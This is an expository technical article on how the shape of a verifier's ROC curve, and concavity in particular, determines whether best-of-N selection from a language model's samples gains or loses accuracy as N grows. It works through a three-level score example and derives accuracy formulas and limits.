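# Concave ROC curves and best-of-N accuracy: when drawing more samples cannot hurt

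## Best-of-N selection, verifier scores and the ROC curve

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question N times, a second program called the verifier scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a reward model (a neural network that predicts how good an answer is), another language model acting as judge, or a set of tests for code.

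A larger batch is more likely to contain a correct answer, but best-of-N accuracy can still fall as N grows, even when the verifier ranks correct answers above wrong ones most of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, took 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and had a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, score them without seeing the question. Its rank accuracy, roughly how often the better answer gets the higher score, was 0.581, where chance would give 0.5. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by about 6 percentage points at N = 256.

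Hiding the question artificially handicaps the reward model, and the same model showed no clear decline when given the question and answer together. But a weak verifier is not the only cause of decline. In one of the paper's simulations, where quality is measured on a scale rather than as right or wrong, the quality of the selected answer still fell at large N with rank accuracy as high as 0.828.

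Whether drawing more samples can make best-of-N less accurate depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, a standard plot of how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. If the curve for a question is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, the chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer to that question never falls as N grows. If the curve is not concave, that chance may or may not fall.

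Dorner, Chen, Cruz and Yang (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved this. The paper came out in July 2025, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the work of Dorner and colleagues for its April 2026 meeting. Most earlier theory either assumed a perfect verifier or asked how fast the verifier's own score climbs with N, which is a different thing from how often the answer is right. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), written at about the same time, lists only two earlier studies of sampling methods that allow for verifier mistakes, both of which work from the average squared error of the scores. Dorner and colleagues use the ROC curve instead and get an exact formula, at the price of restricting themselves to answers that are either right or wrong. (Readers who look up the optimal-transport paper will find ROC spelled out there as "region of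 convergence". The usual reading is "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection.)

### One question at a time

The theory concerns a single fixed question. A language model, the generator, samples N answers to it independently, so the theory does not cover a procedure in which the model reads its first attempt and then revises it. Each answer is either correct or wrong, but the person running the procedure does not know which.

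The base accuracy π is the probability that a single sampled answer to the question is correct. A_N is the probability that the answer best-of-N returns is correct, with ties for the highest score broken at random. Best-of-1 returns the only sample, so A_1 = π. "Drawing more samples hurts" means that A_(N+1) is smaller than A_N for some N.

A_N has a ceiling. No verifier can pick a correct answer out of a batch that contains none, so A_N is at most the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. This is pass@N. All N answers are wrong with probability (1 − π)^N, and therefore

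pass@N = 1 − (1 − π)^N.

If each draw is correct with probability π = 0.5, then pass@N, the probability that at least one of N draws is correct, is about 0.94 with four draws. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) calls this quantity coverage and treats it as the performance of an oracle verifier, one that always recognizes a correct answer. Pass@N never falls as N grows, but best-of-N accuracy matches it only if the verifier is perfect.

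Best-of-N accuracy can fall far below pass@N. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark. With a perfect verifier, best-of-32 accuracy was 0.772, the same as pass@32. It fell to 0.531 when 10% of the verifier's verdicts were flipped at random, and to 0.211 when 50% were flipped, which is no better than not selecting at all.

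A hard question helps explain how accuracy can drop by 24 points even with a verifier that is right nine times out of ten. Suppose 2 answers in 100 are correct. The verifier passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so on average it passes 11.6 answers in 100, of which only 1.8, or about 16%, are correct. With 32 draws, some answer almost certainly passes, and the returned answer is correct about 15% of the time, compared with a pass@32 of 48%.

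### True positives, false positives and the curve

We can describe a verifier's mistakes by setting a threshold and accepting every answer that scores at or above it. The true positive rate T is the share of correct answers accepted, and the false positive rate F is the share of wrong answers accepted. Other fields call T the hit rate, recall or sensitivity, and F the false alarm rate. A good verifier has thresholds with high T and low F.

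Each threshold gives one pair (F, T). The ROC curve plots these pairs as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. For a perfect verifier, the curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve is the diagonal T = F.

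Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N answers, whereas rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a fixed threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise distinguishes accepting by verdict from submitting the highest-scoring candidate. For rejection sampling, π and the pair (F, T) at the chosen threshold determine accuracy. In best-of-N, the score to beat is the highest among the other N − 1 draws, which varies from batch to batch and tends to rise as N grows. Accuracy therefore depends on the whole ROC curve, and as N grows it depends more on the lower-left end, where thresholds are strict.

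Dorner and colleagues proved that, for every N, A_N depends only on the verifier's ROC curve and on π, the fraction of answers that are correct. The curve contains everything relevant about the verifier because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Gui and colleagues point out that doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the selected answer unchanged, and Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, note the same invariance for the curve. π has to be specified separately because T is computed only from correct answers and F only from wrong ones, so the curve does not depend on how common correct answers are.

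### Why the curve does not belong to the verifier alone

In this setting, a verifier's ROC curve depends on the generator and the question as well as the verifier. T is a share of the correct answers that the generator gives to the question, and F is a share of its wrong answers. A different generator gives different wrong answers, which may be much harder or easier to spot.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. It used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, with yes-or-no verdicts, so each pairing gives a single point (F, T) rather than a full curve. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B as verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate thus rose from 0.32 to 0.83 when only the generator changed. The comparison used only problems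 on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the strong model's smaller number of failed problems does not by itself explain the gap. The paper's explanation is that weak generators contradict themselves visibly, while a strong generator that goes wrong early tends to carry the mistake through a coherent, well-organized solution. It supports this with a count of surface errors in the solutions.

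Zhou and colleagues found that T rises steadily as problems get easier, while F shows no clear trend with difficulty. Verifiers tend to generate their own solution and compare it with the one being checked, and on hard problems their own solution is often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. These figures are averages over many problems, and individual problems can differ in either direction.

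The ROC curve in the theorem is for one question and one generator. Even a new prompt or a different sampling temperature can change it, because either one changes the mix of answers the verifier scores.

### A worked example

We use the following made-up question throughout. A verifier scores each answer low, middle or high. Of 100 typical answers, 50 score low, 40 score middle and 10 score high. The last two columns of the table show F and T for a threshold at the score in that row.

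| Score | Answers | Correct | Wrong | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the answers are correct, so π = 0.50. A threshold at "high" accepts 4 of the 50 correct answers and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, which gives T = 0.08 and F = 0.12. Lowering the threshold to "middle" adds 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, which moves the ROC point to T = 0.80 and F = 0.20. The 100 answers represent probabilities, so each new draw scores high with probability 0.10, regardless of earlier draws.

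Three scores give only three points besides the origin, so we have to choose how to draw the curve between them. For best-of-N with random tie-breaking, the right choice is to join the points with straight lines, rather than with a staircase that stays flat until the next threshold and then jumps up. This matters in practice because coarse scores are common. A set of tests may only show whether a program passes or fails. Dorner and colleagues asked language models for a score from 0 to 10, and for some experiments averaged five such scores per answer to get a finer scale.

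The argument, from an appendix to *ROC-n-reroll*, adds random noise to every score, too little for an answer with a middle score ever to overtake one with a high score. Ties then practically never happen. If several answers shared the top score before, each is now equally likely to win, just as with random tie-breaking, so A_N is unchanged for every N.

With noisy scores, however, a threshold can fall inside a level. Suppose it accepts all high answers and half of the middle ones. Because the noise is independent of correctness, the threshold accepts half of the correct middle answers and half of the wrong ones. T becomes (4 + 18)/50 = 0.44 and F becomes (6 + 2)/50 = 0.16, which is the midpoint of the straight line between (0.12, 0.08) and (0.20, 0.80). Other fractions give the other points on the line. Gneiting and Vogel justify the straight lines in much the same way, as random mixtures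 of the two neighboring thresholds. The widely used package scikit-learn also draws its ROC curves with straight lines.

The choice affects the area under the curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 1,616 pairs, the two tie in 568, and the wrong answer scores higher in 316. The AUROC is therefore (1,616 + 284)/2,500 = 0.76, which matches the area under the straight-line curve. The staircase would have an area of only 0.65 because it gives no credit for ties.

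A value of 0.76 is respectable by the usual standards. Gneiting and Vogel propose a scale on which values between 0.75 and 0.85 indicate "substantial" predictive strength. Someone who checked only this figure would have little reason to worry about drawing more answers.

The shape of the curve is less reassuring. It rises slowly from the origin to (0.12, 0.08), which is below the diagonal, so over this stretch it does worse than random scores would. It then rises steeply to (0.20, 0.80) and flattens out on the way to (1, 1). The slopes of the three pieces are about 0.67, 9 and 0.25. The increase from 0.67 to 9 makes the curve non-concave, with a dent near the origin. At a false positive rate of 0.12, a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80) would have a height of 0.48, while the curve is at only 0.08.

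The dent in the ROC curve comes from the ten high-scoring answers. Only 4 of them are correct, compared with 36 of the 40 in the middle. A judge that favors polished solutions could produce this pattern if the most polished ones on this question shared a mistake that is hard to spot. High-scoring answers have little effect on the accuracy of a single draw because they come up one time in ten, but a large batch nearly always contains at least one, and best-of-N then selects it.

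## What a concave ROC curve says about a verifier

Best-of-N always picks the answer with the highest score. This makes sense only if answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores, and the slope of the ROC curve shows whether they are.

### The slope is the likelihood ratio

In the worked example, the middle piece of the curve has a slope of 9 because T rises by 0.72 there while F rises by 0.08. These increases are the probabilities that a correct answer and a wrong answer, respectively, get a middle score. The slope is therefore the likelihood ratio L of a middle score, so a correct answer is nine times as likely as a wrong answer to get one.

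Continuous scores work the same way. Let p(s) be the density of the score s among correct answers and q(s) its density among wrong ones. Lowering the threshold from s by a tiny amount ds adds p(s)ds to T and q(s)ds to F, so the slope at that point is

p(s)/q(s) = L(s).

Medlock and Oppenheim (2020) derive this in one line in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* by differentiating T and F with respect to the threshold. If only correct answers receive a certain score, L is infinite at that score and the curve is vertical there.

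### From likelihood ratio to local precision

The likelihood ratio compares how often correct and wrong answers get a score. Someone choosing an answer wants to know the reverse: given the score, how likely is the answer to be correct? This is the local precision. Of all the answers the generator gives, a share πp(s) is correct with score s and a share (1 − π)q(s) is wrong with score s. Dividing the correct share by the total, and then dividing top and bottom by q(s), gives

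local precision = πp/(πp + (1 − π)q) = πL/(πL + 1 − π).

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − π)/(πL + 1 − π), which grows as L grows, provided π is neither 0 nor 1. For a given question and generator, the following statements are therefore equivalent:

- The ROC curve is concave.
- The likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises.
- Local precision never falls as the score rises.

Scores fall from left to right along the ROC curve, and the slope at each score is the likelihood ratio L. If the slope never increases from left to right, L never increases as the score falls. Neither does local precision, because it rises and falls with L.

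Gneiting and Vogel proved the equivalence separately for continuous and discrete scores. They knew of no earlier rigorous treatment, although textbooks had alluded to the result since the 1970s. Part of it was already in use in banking. In *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, Tasche (2006) used Bayes' formula to show that the likelihood ratio of a credit score is monotone exactly when the probability of default given the score is monotone.

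Here is the worked example again, with a column for a much weaker generator:

| Score | Slope (L) | Local precision, π = 0.5 | Local precision, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The figures for π = 0.5 match a direct count of the 100 answers. If the curve were concave, the slopes would decrease from the top row to the bottom, but the middle row breaks that order.

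The last column is for a generator that is right only one time in ten, but whose correct and wrong answers receive each score in the same proportions as before. Every local precision drops, but middle scores are still the most reliable and the ROC curve is the same. Concavity does not depend on π because L does not involve π.

Concavity depends on how the generator's correct and wrong answers score. Suppose a new prompt stops the generator from making the polished mistake in the example, and the six wrong answers that used to score high now score low. Only correct answers then score high. The curve's three slopes become infinite, 9 and about 0.22. Because they decrease from left to right, the curve is concave, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

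If even one of those six wrong answers still scored high, the curve would not be concave, because high-scoring answers would be right 4 times out of 5 and middle-scoring ones 9 times out of 10. A non-concave curve means that some lower score is better than a higher one, and the top scores can still be good in absolute terms. Such a curve can also stay above the diagonal from start to finish, as it does for a score that Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018) construct in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*. The score has three bands whose likelihood ratios, from the top band down, are 7/6, 10/6 and 1/6.

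### What the AUROC misses

The example's AUROC of 0.76 is not enough to infer any of this. A set of tests that passes 76% of correct answers and 24% of wrong ones has a curve made of two straight lines that meet at (0.24, 0.76). The area under this curve is also 0.76, but the curve is concave because its slope falls from about 3.2 to 0.32. At π = 0.5, an answer with the top score is correct 76% of the time under these tests and 40% of the time under the example's verifier.

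The AUROC doesn't show the difference because it averages over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and few of those pairs involve the dent. Ranking middle-scoring answers above high-scoring ones would fix 216 wrongly ranked pairs and break 16 correctly ranked ones. This net gain of 200 pairs out of 2,500 would raise the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.84, even though the fault affects every high-scoring answer.

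(A verifier that only passes or fails answers cannot have this fault unless it is worse than chance. Its curve has slopes T/F and (1 − T)/(1 − F), and the first is at least as large as the second exactly when T is at least F.)

### Why statisticians call such a score irrational to use

Suppose we want to accept as many correct answers as possible while accepting at most 8% of the wrong ones. In the example, the best we can do with a threshold on the score is to accept a random two thirds of the high-scoring answers, which gives T = 0.053. Accepting only the middle-scoring answers also means accepting 8% of the wrong ones, but it gives T = 0.72.

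This is an instance of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to decide between two hypotheses. For any allowed false positive rate, accepting the scores with the largest likelihood ratios first gives the highest true positive rate. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) point out that a threshold on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the probability of being positive, which for a verifier is local precision. They also show that the best possible ROC curve is always concave. A non-concave curve is therefore a sign that the score contains information about correctness that a plain threshold discards.

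The same problem is more serious in medicine. If a diagnostic score behaved like the verifier in the example, a doctor who treated only patients above a strict threshold would send the middle scorers home, although they are more likely to be ill than the high scorers. Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues (2010), who wrote that direct use of a score with a non-concave curve "must be considered irrational" and, for medical decisions, "unethical".

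The converse is also true and more useful for best-of-N. Medlock and Oppenheim proved, for continuous scores with smooth curves, that if thresholds on a score produce a concave curve, no other way of using that score does better. This is because if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, accepting the highest scores first also accepts the largest likelihood ratios first.

For non-concave curves, they find the best one by cutting the curve into pieces and rejoining them in order of slope, steepest first. In the example, this puts the middle piece first, and the curve then runs through (0.08, 0.72) and (0.20, 0.80). At a false positive rate of 0.12, its height is about 0.75, compared with 0.48 for the straight line across the dent.

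Concavity means only that the verifier's ordering contains no reversals, so a verifier can be optimal for its score and still be useless. For example, scores unrelated to correctness give the diagonal, which is concave. Its slope is 1 everywhere and local precision equals π at every score, so no rule can use these scores to pick out correct answers better than chance.

### "Concave", "convex" and "proper"

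These ideas are older than the name ROC, which dates from the 1950s. According to Sacchetto and Gasparini, the classical literature on the Neyman-Pearson lemma already contained the main properties of the optimal ROC curve, though not under that name. Egan's 1975 book on signal detection distinguished "proper" from "improper" curves, and researchers in psychology and medicine still call concave curves "proper". Sacchetto and Gasparini complain that everybody still uses non-concave ROC curves despite agreeing that the curves should be concave.

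Gneiting and Vogel warn that the machine learning literature typically calls concave ROC curves "convex", probably because the region under a concave curve is a convex set. In mathematics, a convex curve is instead one whose slope increases from left to right. Medlock and Oppenheim use the word in this mathematical sense, so a "convex region" in their paper is a dent. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, use it to mean concave, so their "convex" curves are the ones without dents. The safest way to tell which sense a paper intends is to check whether the slope increases or decreases from left to right.

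### Why a jagged plot is not proof of a fault

So far we have assumed the ROC curve is known. In practice, we must estimate it from a finite number of graded answers, and the estimate is almost never exactly concave, even if the true curve is.

With a fine-grained score and no ties, the ROC curve plotted from a sample can fail to be concave even when the true curve is concave. The plot follows the answers from the highest score to the lowest, moving one step up for each correct answer and one step to the right for each wrong one. A step up after a step to the right makes a dent, so the plot is concave only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. For example, if a sample has five correct and five wrong answers and the scores are unrelated to correctness, the true curve is the diagonal, but only one of the 252 equally likely orders of correct and wrong answers gives a concave plot.

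Coarse scores give the ROC curve fewer steps, but chance can still put two neighboring slopes in the wrong order. This is most likely when the true slopes are close together or when few answers receive one of the scores.

Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, bound how far a plotted ROC curve is from the true one. They use the Lévy distance, the smallest amount by which one has to shift a curve both sideways and vertically, in each direction, to enclose the other. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the plotted curve is within about 0.21 of the true one with at least 95% probability. With 500 of each, this shrinks to about 0.07. The bound is a worst case, but dents much smaller than the bound deserve little attention without further evidence. Dorner and colleagues mention "some non-concavity" in the curve of Llama-3.2-3B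 as a verifier on one grade-school mathematics question. They sampled 1,000 answers per question for these curves, but even with that many, the plot alone isn't enough to tell whether the verifier has a real fault.

One way to deal with the noise is to assume that the true curve is concave and look for the concave curve that fits the data best. The usual answer is the least concave majorant: the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below the plotted one. Picture a string stretched tight over the top of the plot. A procedure called pool-adjacent-violators finds it step by step:

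1. Compute the slope for each score level.
2. If a higher level has a smaller slope than the level just below it, combine the two and compute their joint slope.
3. Repeat until no such pair remains.

In the worked example, the high and middle levels violate the order. Together they contain 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which gives a slope of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The low level has a smaller slope, 0.25, so the procedure stops. The new curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80) and then to (1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.80 rather than 0.76.

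Tcheuko and Samuelson show that this is the maximum likelihood estimate under a monotone likelihood ratio, a method they take from Lloyd. If two neighboring levels in the data have slopes in the wrong order, the best fit that respects the order gives each level the slope of the two combined. The resulting AUROC estimate is higher than the ordinary one but varies less from sample to sample. Another option is to fit a smooth parametric curve that is always concave, although the standard model with two Gaussian distributions gives a concave curve only if both have the same spread.

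All of these methods assume concavity, which is what we want to check. Tcheuko and Samuelson applied theirs to radiologists who had rated breast lesions from one to ten for signs of cancer. One radiologist's plotted curve had dents, and pooling reduced the ten ratings to six levels. Tcheuko and Samuelson attributed the dents to small samples because they were confident that doctors would not systematically give lower ratings to malignant lesions. The average curve over all the radiologists supported this explanation.

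That seems reasonable for radiologists but much less safe for a reward model or a language model acting as judge, which might well give its highest scores to a fluent but wrong answer. Hajek and Kang prove that the least concave majorant is never further from the true curve than the raw plot is, but their proof needs the true curve to be concave. If the dent is real, the majorant hides it. Merging the levels when choosing an answer, rather than just when drawing the curve, does remove the dent. Tasche sensibly argues that monotonicity is hard to verify in practice for credit scores, but a plot that visibly violates it is a reason to question the score.

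A more direct check is to compare local precision at the two suspect levels. Suppose the 100 answers in the worked example were a real sample. The high and middle levels together contain 50 answers, 10 of them wrong. If wrong answers were equally common at both levels, six or more of the 10 would be among the ten high-scoring answers in only about one sample in 500. So 100 graded answers would be enough to make a dent of this size hard to dismiss as noise, at least if these two levels were suspected beforehand. A score from 0 to 10 has 55 pairs of levels, and the worst-looking pair will often look bad by chance. Grading a fresh batch of answers and checking only the suspected pair avoids this problem.

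## Best-of-N accuracy computed from the ROC curve

Best-of-N accuracy, A_N, is the average local precision of the winning score. To compute it, we need each score's local precision and its probability of winning.

### When scores come in levels

We number the score levels from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the share of all answers that score at level b or below, with R_0 = 0. In the worked example, R is 0.5 for low scores, 0.9 for middle scores and 1 for high scores.

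The highest of N scores is at or below level b only if all N answers are, which has probability R_b^N. Subtracting the probability that all N are at lower levels leaves the probability that the top score falls exactly in level b:

R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N.

If it does, best-of-N returns a random one of the answers at that level. This answer is correct with the local precision of the level, because the answers are independent and the other draws carry no further information about it. Adding up the levels gives

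A_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × (local precision at level b).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves this formula for scores sorted into bins. The local precisions in the worked example are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for low, middle and high scores, so

A_N = 0.2 × 0.5^N + 0.9 × (0.9^N − 0.5^N) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9^N) = 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5^N + 0.5 × 0.9^N.

The table shows how likely each level is to contain the top score, followed by A_N. The last column is for the pass/fail tests from the previous section, which have the same AUROC as the worked example.

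| N | Top score low | Top score middle | Top score high | A_N, worked example | A_N, pass/fail tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0.190 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.604 | 0.271 | 0.677 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.594 | 0.344 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.427 | 0.570 | 0.612 | 0.758 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 0.493 | 0.760 |
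| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.760 |

Accuracy in the worked example rises at first because extra draws replace low-scoring winners with middle-scoring ones. It falls after N = 4 because few batches still have a low top score and extra draws mostly replace middle-scoring winners with high-scoring ones, which are correct less often. At N = 16, best-of-N is slightly worse than a single draw. Almost every batch of 16 contains a correct answer (pass@16 is above 0.9999), but best-of-16 selects a correct answer less than half the time.

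The tests only pass or fail an answer, so their formula is shorter. Half of all answers pass, 76% of those are correct, and 24% of the answers that fail are correct. This gives A_N = 0.76 − 0.52 × 0.5^N, which rises toward 0.76 as N grows.

(With a pass/fail verifier, it also matters what happens if every answer fails. Best-of-N then returns a random failed answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also analyzes a rule that returns nothing in that case and counts it as a failure. For these tests, that rule has an accuracy of only 0.38 at N = 1, but by N = 8 the two rules differ by about 0.001.)

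### The integral formula

If scores are fine-grained enough never to tie, we can use the ROC curve directly. It is easiest to compute the probability that the returned answer is wrong.

1. Take one of the N answers, say the first. It is wrong with probability 1 − π.
2. Suppose it is wrong, and place a threshold at its score. Let F be the false positive rate of this threshold, which is the share of wrong answers that score at least as high. Because the first answer is itself a random wrong answer, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a random wrong answer is among the top 10% of wrong answers 10% of the time.
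3. Any other answer scores below this threshold with probability ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)). The first term covers wrong answers below the threshold and the second covers correct ones.
4. The first answer wins if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F means integrating from 0 to 1.
5. Each of the N answers is equally likely to be a wrong winner, and only one answer can win, so we multiply by N.

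Subtracting the result from 1 gives

A_N = 1 − (1 − π) N ∫ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

Dorner and colleagues state this formula for N ≥ 2, but it also holds for N = 1, where the integral is 1 and A_1 = π.

If we start with a correct answer instead, the same steps give A_N = πN ∫ψ^(N−1) dT, where the integral runs along the vertical axis of the ROC plot. The proof in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also starts with a correct answer, but it expresses the result in terms of score distributions rather than the ROC curve. Starting with a wrong answer is usually more convenient because an ROC curve gives T as a function of F.

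The integral also covers scores with ties if we join the ROC points with straight lines. In the worked example, ψ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.9 as F goes from 0 to 0.12, then to 0.5 at F = 0.20, and then to 0 at F = 1. For N = 2 the integral is simply the area under ψ:

0.12 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.37.

The formula gives A_2 = 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.37 = 0.63, as in the table. For general N, each straight piece contributes (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × (1 − local precision) to the probability of a wrong answer, so the integral equals the sum over levels.

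### The published proof and where it came from

Dorner and colleagues take a longer route to the integral. They start with a batch that contains exactly p correct answers and k wrong ones, where p + k = N and k is at least 1. Best-of-N succeeds on such a batch unless one of the k wrong answers outscores everything else, so its success probability is

H(k, p) = 1 − k ∫(1 − T(F))^p (1 − F)^(k−1) dF.

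If the batch has no wrong answers, H is 1. The number of correct answers in a batch follows a binomial distribution, so the next step averages H over that distribution. The resulting sum has one term for each possible number of wrong answers. It simplifies because k times "N choose k" equals N times "N − 1 choose k − 1", which turns the sum into the binomial expansion of ψ^(N−1). (The term for a batch with no wrong answers appears in the printed proof as nπ^n. It should be π^n, but it cancels in either case.)

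A blog post, *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers* (Scherlis, 2021), inspired the idea of writing H as an integral over the ROC curve. Scherlis wanted a version of the AUROC that gives more weight to one end of the curve, and compared several examples at once instead of one positive and one negative. One of the variants is the probability that a single positive example outscores M negative ones, which is H(M, 1) in the notation above.

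The most general version in the post is the probability that *every* one of several positive examples outscores all the negative ones. Best-of-N only requires one correct answer to score highest. Scherlis was instead thinking of a classifier for an AI safety project at Redwood Research, which had to catch nearly every text snippet describing an injury. The ordinary AUROC was good enough for that project, so the team never tried the new measure. Psychologists had worked on a similar problem earlier. *An extension of Green's area theorem* (2018) extends the link between the AUROC and pairwise choices to larger sets of alternatives.

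### Checking the formula on simple verifiers

A perfect verifier has T = 1 for every F, so ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F). The integral of ψ^(N−1) is then (1 − π)^(N−1)/N, and the formula gives A_N = 1 − (1 − π)^N, which is pass@N.

If the scores are unrelated to correctness, T = F and ψ(F) = 1 − F. The integral is 1/N, so A_N = π for every N, and drawing more answers does not change the accuracy.

The worst possible verifier ranks every wrong answer above every correct one. T is then 0 until F reaches 1, and the formula gives A_N = π^N, the probability that all N answers are correct. Only in that case does this verifier return a correct answer. With π = 0.5 and N = 4, accuracy can therefore range from 0.06 to 0.94, depending on the verifier.

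### Why the AUROC decides the first step

For N = 2 the integral contains ψ itself rather than a power of it. The area under 1 − F is 1/2 and the area under 1 − T(F) is 1 − AUROC, so the formula becomes

A_2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC.

Counting the cases directly gives the same result. Both answers are correct with probability π², so best-of-2 is correct. Exactly one answer is correct with probability 2π(1 − π), and the verifier selects it with probability AUROC. If both answers are wrong, best-of-2 is wrong regardless of the verifier.

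The gain from the second draw is therefore

A_2 − A_1 = π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1).

Drawing two answers instead of one improves accuracy exactly when the AUROC is above 0.5, even if the ROC curve is not concave. In the worked example, the gain is 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.13. The pass/fail tests give the same gain because they have the same AUROC.

The gain from a second draw is at most π(1 − π), so it is small on very hard and very easy questions. If 2% of answers are correct, a second draw adds just under 2 percentage points even with a perfect verifier.

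From N = 3 on, the AUROC is no longer enough to determine best-of-N accuracy. A_3 depends on the area under ψ², which gives more weight to the lower-left end of the curve, where ψ is large. In the table, the worked example's verifier is about 2 percentage points behind the tests at N = 3 and 27 points behind at N = 16. Comparing the two verifiers by AUROC, or by accuracy with two samples per question, would show no difference.

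### What happens when N is very large

As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks toward zero wherever ψ is below 1. Only a strip near F = 0, with width roughly proportional to 1/N, still contributes to the accuracy. Accuracy at large N therefore depends on the shape of the ROC curve near F = 0.

Suppose first that the curve starts at the origin, so T(0) = 0, and has a finite slope T'(0) there. For small F, T(F) is about T'(0) × F, and therefore

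ψ(F) ≈ 1 − cF, where c = πT'(0) + 1 − π.

The integral of (1 − cF)^(N−1) over the strip is about 1/(cN). The N in front of the integral cancels the N in the denominator, which leaves

A_N → 1 − (1 − π)/c = πT'(0)/(πT'(0) + 1 − π).

This is the formula for local precision, with the slope at the origin as the likelihood ratio. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the accuracy of the answers at the top of the score range. In the worked example, the slope at the origin is 2/3, which gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. The tests have a slope of about 3.17 there, which gives 0.76.

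Dorner and colleagues prove the limit by fixing the number of correct answers at its average, Nπ, and then showing that random variation around this average stops mattering as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* instead follows the top score, which moves toward the upper end of the score range. A_N then approaches the local precision there, provided that local precision converges. This argument gives no limit if local precision keeps oscillating.

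The limit also depends on π. With the worked example's ROC curve but a generator that is right 10% of the time (π = 0.1), A_N starts at 0.100, peaks at 0.197 for N = 6 and then falls toward 0.069. The peak comes at a larger N than with π = 0.5.

### When some correct answers outscore every wrong one

The result is different if T(0) is above 0. The ROC curve then starts with a vertical piece, which means that some threshold accepts a share T(0) of the correct answers and no wrong answers at all. Each draw has probability πT(0) of being one of these unbeatable answers. Best-of-N succeeds whenever the batch contains at least one, so

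A_N ≥ 1 − (1 − πT(0))^N,

which goes to 1.

The new prompt from the previous section stops the generator from making its polished mistake, so only the four correct answers score high. T(0) is 0.08, each draw has a 4% chance of being one of those four answers, and the limit on accuracy rises from 0.4 to 1. At N = 16, accuracy is 0.95 instead of 0.49.

If just one wrong answer still scored high along with them, the limit would be 0.8. A limit of 1 therefore makes a very strong demand on the verifier. There must be scores that wrong answers essentially never reach, or at least the local precision must approach 1 at the top. (The second possibility covers curves that start at the origin with an infinite slope.)

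The limit may also have little bearing on batches of practical size. If a share r of all answers is in the top level, a batch of N contains none of them with probability (1 − r)^N. In the worked example r is 0.1, so a batch of seven will more likely than not include a top-level answer. With r = 0.001, that would take 693 draws. A verifier whose worst mistakes are that rare could have very poor accuracy in the limit and still work well with 16 or 32 samples.

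### Computing A_N from a finite set of graded answers

In practice we have n scored and graded answers rather than exact probabilities. One option is to estimate the ROC curve and π from these answers and put the estimates into the integral. Dorner and colleagues do this, and their predictions closely match simulated best-of-N runs.

This method treats the n answers as if they were the whole distribution, so an imaginary batch can contain the same answer twice. Another option is to average over every possible batch of N *different* answers from the pool. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives an exact formula for this average. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest. The answer at rank j wins if the batch includes it and none of the j − 1 answers above it. The other N − 1 members must then come from the n − j answers below it, so its probability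 of winning is

("n − j choose N − 1") / ("n choose N").

The estimate of A_N is the sum of these probabilities over the correct answers. If several answers tie, each gets the average correctness of the tied group, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

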